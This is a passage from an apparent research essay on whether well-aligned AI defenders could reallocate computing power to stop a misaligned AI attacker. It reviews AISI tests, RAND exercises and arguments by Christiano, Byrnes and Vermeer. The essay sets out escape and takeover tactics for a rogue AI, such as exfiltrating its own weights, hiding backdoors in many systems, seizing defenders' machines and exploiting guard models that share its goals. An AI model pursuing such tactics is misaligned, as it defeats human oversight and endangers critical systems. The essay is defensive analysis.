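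### An attacker that does not need to concentrate

If each doubling of computing power adds the same amount to the chance of success, an attacker loses little by spreading out. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of taking one system with all its computing power. Dividing that power equally among twenty systems leaves each attack with 4.3 fewer doublings, which at 5.4 percentage points per doubling lowers its chance of success to about 27 percent. If the twenty results are independent, the attacker has a 99.8 percent chance of taking at least one system, and on average it takes more than five.

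A central reserve then has no particular point to reinforce. The defenders face the same diminishing returns, so they too do best by spreading out most of their computing power, as a static defence already does.

The low cost of attempts in AISI's tests makes this a practical worry. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. An attacker with a tenth of the world's computing power could make a great many such attempts on every system at once, and would run out of promising things to try before it ran out of computing power.

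Some attacks do need a minimum amount of computing power. One of AISI's simulated networks, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. If taking over a well-defended grid needs a million times as much, an attacker with limited computing power has to concentrate it, and the 90-to-10 example becomes a better guide. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. Defences that make each attack take longer therefore push the attacker to concentrate, which is when a reserve can help.

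### What computing power cannot hurry

The model's answer provides no protection until it takes effect. Locking an account works almost at once, but a patch works only after users install it.

Physical repair is slower than computation. A model can work out in minutes how to route electricity around a burnt-out transformer, but a replacement for a very large one can take more than a year to arrive. More computing power might find a better way to share out the remaining supply, but it can't build transformers, and building them faster requires factories that already exist.

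Medicine has the same problem. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. A model that produced the design instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months, most of which went on trials and manufacturing. AI could also shorten parts of those stages, for example by predicting which candidates are likely to fail, but researchers would still have to give the vaccine to people and wait to see whether they fall ill. Stocks of masks and of treatments that work against many infections are more like a garrison than a mobile reserve, because they would have to be in place before an outbreak of an engineered disease.

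Legal authority also takes time to obtain. In April 2021 an American court let the FBI delete intruders' programs from hundreds of privately owned email servers, more than five weeks after Microsoft had disclosed the flaws the intruders used. The order covered only computers in the United States, and an AI attacker would not confine itself to one country. Vermeer describes this difficulty with a different measure, halting the routing of internet traffic. The US government would have to take control of nearly all the largest network providers at once, and most of them are probably based abroad.

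A law could settle in advance who may declare an emergency, which computers they may then use and for how long, and who pays if the alarm was false. Such a law would be hard to write well, because an official who can take over most of the country's computing power has a good deal of power over everyone else.

### Many owners instead of one

In the example, one commander held all 90 units. Suppose instead that ten companies each have 9 units and defend two systems. The attacker uses its 10 units against one system. The company that owns it can move all its units there, leaving its other system undefended, and still have one unit fewer than the attacker. The other nine companies have 81 units between them, and any one of them could supply the missing unit.

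A company asked to lend machines may hesitate because doing so weakens its own defence when another attack may be coming. It also cannot easily check that the emergency is real, and the AI system asking for help might be the misaligned one. Its staff may not want another company's programs on machines that also hold its own secrets.

Gupta and colleagues studied gifts between defenders, which worked by changing where the attacker struck. Companies therefore have a reason to agree before an attack that they will share computing power, and to let the attacker know about the agreement.

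RAND ran an exercise four times in which participants played senior American officials during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, the response depended on working out who or what was responsible. An attack by a misaligned AI might at first look like one by a foreign state, and countries that suspect each other are unlikely to lend each other computing power.

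### Harm done before anyone notices

No reserve can recover something that an intruder has already copied, such as an AI model's weights. If a misaligned AI sends its own weights to computers outside its developer's control, shutting down every machine the developer owns will not stop the copies. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) recommends protecting weights before any emergency. In the terms used earlier, the weights are a site with almost no holding time, so they need a static defence strong enough to hold by itself.

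A patient attacker can extend the same advantage to other sites by spending months hiding a way into each of the twenty systems, using little computing power and setting off no alarms. It could then strike them all at once, and a shared reserve sized for one attack would be too small.

The defenders' best response is to use some of their computing power to watch for attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* suggests borrowing a method from intelligence agencies, which list the signs they would expect before an event and then look for them systematically. In the example, the 4.2 units that stay at each system could do this work until they are needed for defence. Keeping nearly all 90 units in a central pool would win more battles in theory, but nothing at the individual systems would detect the start of an attack.

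### When the reserve is the target

An attacker can also target the defenders' computing power. If the defenders have 90 units and the intruder has 10, disabling data centres that hold 10 of the defenders' units reduces their advantage from 9:1 to 8:1. If the intruder takes control of those machines instead, the ratio falls to 80 against 20, or 4:1. Once it has captured 40 units, the two sides are equal. A misaligned AI therefore has more reason to steal machines than to destroy them, and defenders should protect the software that assigns work to their machines at least as well as they protect the twenty systems.

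Housing the reserve in a few places adds to the danger. Vermeer cites an estimate that 50 to 70 percent of all internet traffic in 2016 passed through data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia. A power failure could disable much of a reserve concentrated in this way, and lost connections could prevent machines that were still running from helping. Spreading the reserve over several regions and power supplies reduces this risk and adds little to response time, since data crosses a continent in a fraction of a second.

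Defenders can also protect themselves by reducing the attacker's computing power. If they cut the attacker off from 5.5 of its 10 units, it has 4.5 left, and their even spread of 4.5 per system is enough without moving anything. Attackers often depend on machines that somebody else can switch off. In September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage campaign, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, in which AI agents carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty targets. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models, so the company could close the accounts. An AI that has copied itself to hidden machines would be much harder to cut off.

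Vermeer considers a more aggressive version called digital vermin, programs that copy themselves onto the machines a rogue AI is using and waste processing time. They would have to change themselves fast enough to survive there. People could remove them afterwards with a built-in off switch, but the rogue AI might find it first. If the programs also spread to the defenders' machines, they could reduce both sides' computing power without shifting the ratio in the defenders' favour.

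### Defenders with the same weakness

Adding more copies of a model does not help if they all fail in the same way. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the defenders' model has a flaw the attacker knows about, such as a form of words that makes it ignore an intruder. The defence then has a 5 percent chance of failing, whether there is one copy at the site or ten thousand. If a second model checked the same activity and had an independent 5 percent chance of failure, the chance that both fail would be 0.25 percent. Two large models are rarely independent, because their developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods.

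The worst shared flaw would be misalignment. If the attacker is a copy of the model that guards the twenty systems, or a closely related model, some of the guards may share its goals. An unknown number of the defenders' 90 units would then be on the attacker's side, and moving units to the attacked system could weaken its defence.

Using several different models slows the reserve down. Each model must be on the disks, tested and set up for the systems it may have to protect, and a machine that can run any of three models needs three times the storage. Using different models still seems worthwhile for at least part of the reserve, because numbers alone do not reduce the risk.

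### The attacker can switch too

A misaligned AI can also move its computing power, perhaps more easily than its opponents. Its agents can switch targets without getting an owner's permission, checking a contract or considering the work they leave unfinished. If it could always move its computing power after the defenders had moved theirs, the defenders would again need 200 units, as on Guan and colleagues' fully linked networks.

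Whether the attacker effectively moves last depends on how long it must work at a new target. Suppose it needs 30 minutes to do serious harm to a system it has not visited before, and the defenders need 10 minutes to notice the switch and follow. The defenders then arrive 20 minutes before it can do that harm, however often it switches targets. If the attacker has already hidden a way in and needs only 2 minutes, they arrive 8 minutes too late. Finding and closing these hidden entrances may therefore help the defenders more than making their own machines switch faster.

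### Arguments about AI defenders

Researchers have argued for years over whether well-behaved AI systems could protect the world from a misaligned one. They have written little about moving computing power after an attack begins, but several of their arguments are relevant to whether doing so would be enough.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) based a general case for optimism on the assumption that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can do something equivalent. If people hold 90 units of resources and the AI holds 10, people could form nine groups, each as well equipped as the AI. If every group can copy the AI's methods, each should end up with about as much influence as the AI, and people should keep about 90 percent of the total.

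This argument is about how much of the future each group will control, and it doesn't require anyone to rush to a site under attack. It works better for gaining influence than for preventing damage. If nine groups can each copy a plan to build factories, they will own most of the factories, but being able to copy a plan to release a disease doesn't make them any safer from it.

In the comments on the post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that people may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI which defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes. Dai suggested treating the assumption as a goal to work towards. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, and added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. The defenders could then lose their 90 percent without being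 attacked.

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, doubts that the two sides would be evenly matched even with equal resources. In a passage from *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* that Max Ra quoted in a comment, Byrnes writes that out-of-control AIs have advantages such as being able to steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics and blackouts. They also do not have to get different human actors to agree. These advantages correspond closely to the weak points of a computing reserve, though Byrnes was not discussing reserves. Theft changes the ratio of computing power between the two sides, lies can cause machines to be assigned to the wrong task or held back, pandemics and blackouts do harm that computing power cannot quickly repair, and the machines' owners need time to agree.

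The outcome also depends on how strong the misaligned AI is when it acts. Holden Karnofsky's *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AIs no cleverer than people could still win by outnumbering them and controlling more resources. This supports the proposal's emphasis on who holds most of the computing power, but it also means that losing the majority would be very dangerous. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a misaligned AI might attack while it is still weak, because it expects its developer to replace it and prefers a small chance of success to none. Defenders with 90 percent of the computing power would have a fair chance against such an attacker, unless its first target had no holding time.

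Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens as attacker and defenders both invest more. Suppose a system has 100 flaws and the defenders always make nine times the attacker's effort. With 1 unit of effort against 9, the attacker finds an average of 0.91 flaws that the defenders have missed. With 5 against 45 the average is 2.75, and with 10 against 90 it is 1. Once the defenders reach 100 units, it is zero. Growth in investment on both sides therefore helps the attacker until the defenders have found half the flaws, and helps the defenders after that. They expect the same pattern in ground invasions and perhaps in drone swarms. They don't expect it in missile defence, where interceptors sometimes miss, so more missiles on both sides mean more hits.

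Their general model covers a single round in which both sides use everything they have at once, so it cannot represent reinforcements. They suspected that more rounds would not change the pattern, but had not examined this in depth. Their result therefore supports having a lot of defensive computing power, which might eventually find nearly every flaw, but does not address whether to move it during an attack.

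Timing is the whole subject of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*. They imagine a first powerful AI that wants to disable any rival before the rival can protect itself. The attacker wins if

attack time < lag + defence time,

where the lag is how much later the second AI reaches the same stage of development. Computing power enters only through its effect on these times. With an average lag of 15, an attack time of 30 and a defence time of 3, the attacker almost never wins. With a lag of 60, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 3, it almost always does.

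The same inequality describes a reserve of computing power if the lag is the time before the defenders notice the attack. In the second case, extra machines can cut the defence time from 3 to nearly 0, but the defenders are still 54 units of time too late. With no lag, an attack time of 6 and a defence time of 9, doubling the computing power could cut the defence time to 4.5 and save the system, if the work can be divided evenly among the machines. Some of the work can't be divided, because one step often depends on the result of the previous one.

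Vermeer comes closest to the proposal. A hunter/killer AI might have whole data centres to use, while the rogue AI would have to find machines and get past their defences. Vermeer thinks this advantage might make up for the restrictions people would need to place on the hunter to keep it under control, if capability depends in practice on available computing power. AISI's results suggest that it does, but with quickly diminishing returns. Vermeer does not discuss how fast the data centres could change tasks, or how to choose between several places under attack.

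Vermeer's paper also leaves open whether a program can be strong enough to beat a rogue AI and still remain under human control. Vermeer considers AI tools highly speculative, but more promising than the paper's other two options, which are shutting down the internet and setting off nuclear weapons in space to destroy electronics. All three are meant for a rogue AI that has already spread around the world. The paper does not cover faster local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre. It concludes that governments should plan and coordinate the three global responses before a crisis.

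Vermeer proposes using the three options in layers, with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown to stop the rogue AI from spreading and coordinating, and nuclear weapons only if everything else fails. A reserve of computing power reaches the attacked systems over the same internet as the attacker, so a shutdown would cut most of it off from those systems. The nuclear option could destroy much of the reserve, along with its power supply. Defenders who expect to need a shutdown should therefore place trusted models and machines at the most important systems beforehand, where they can keep working without a connection.
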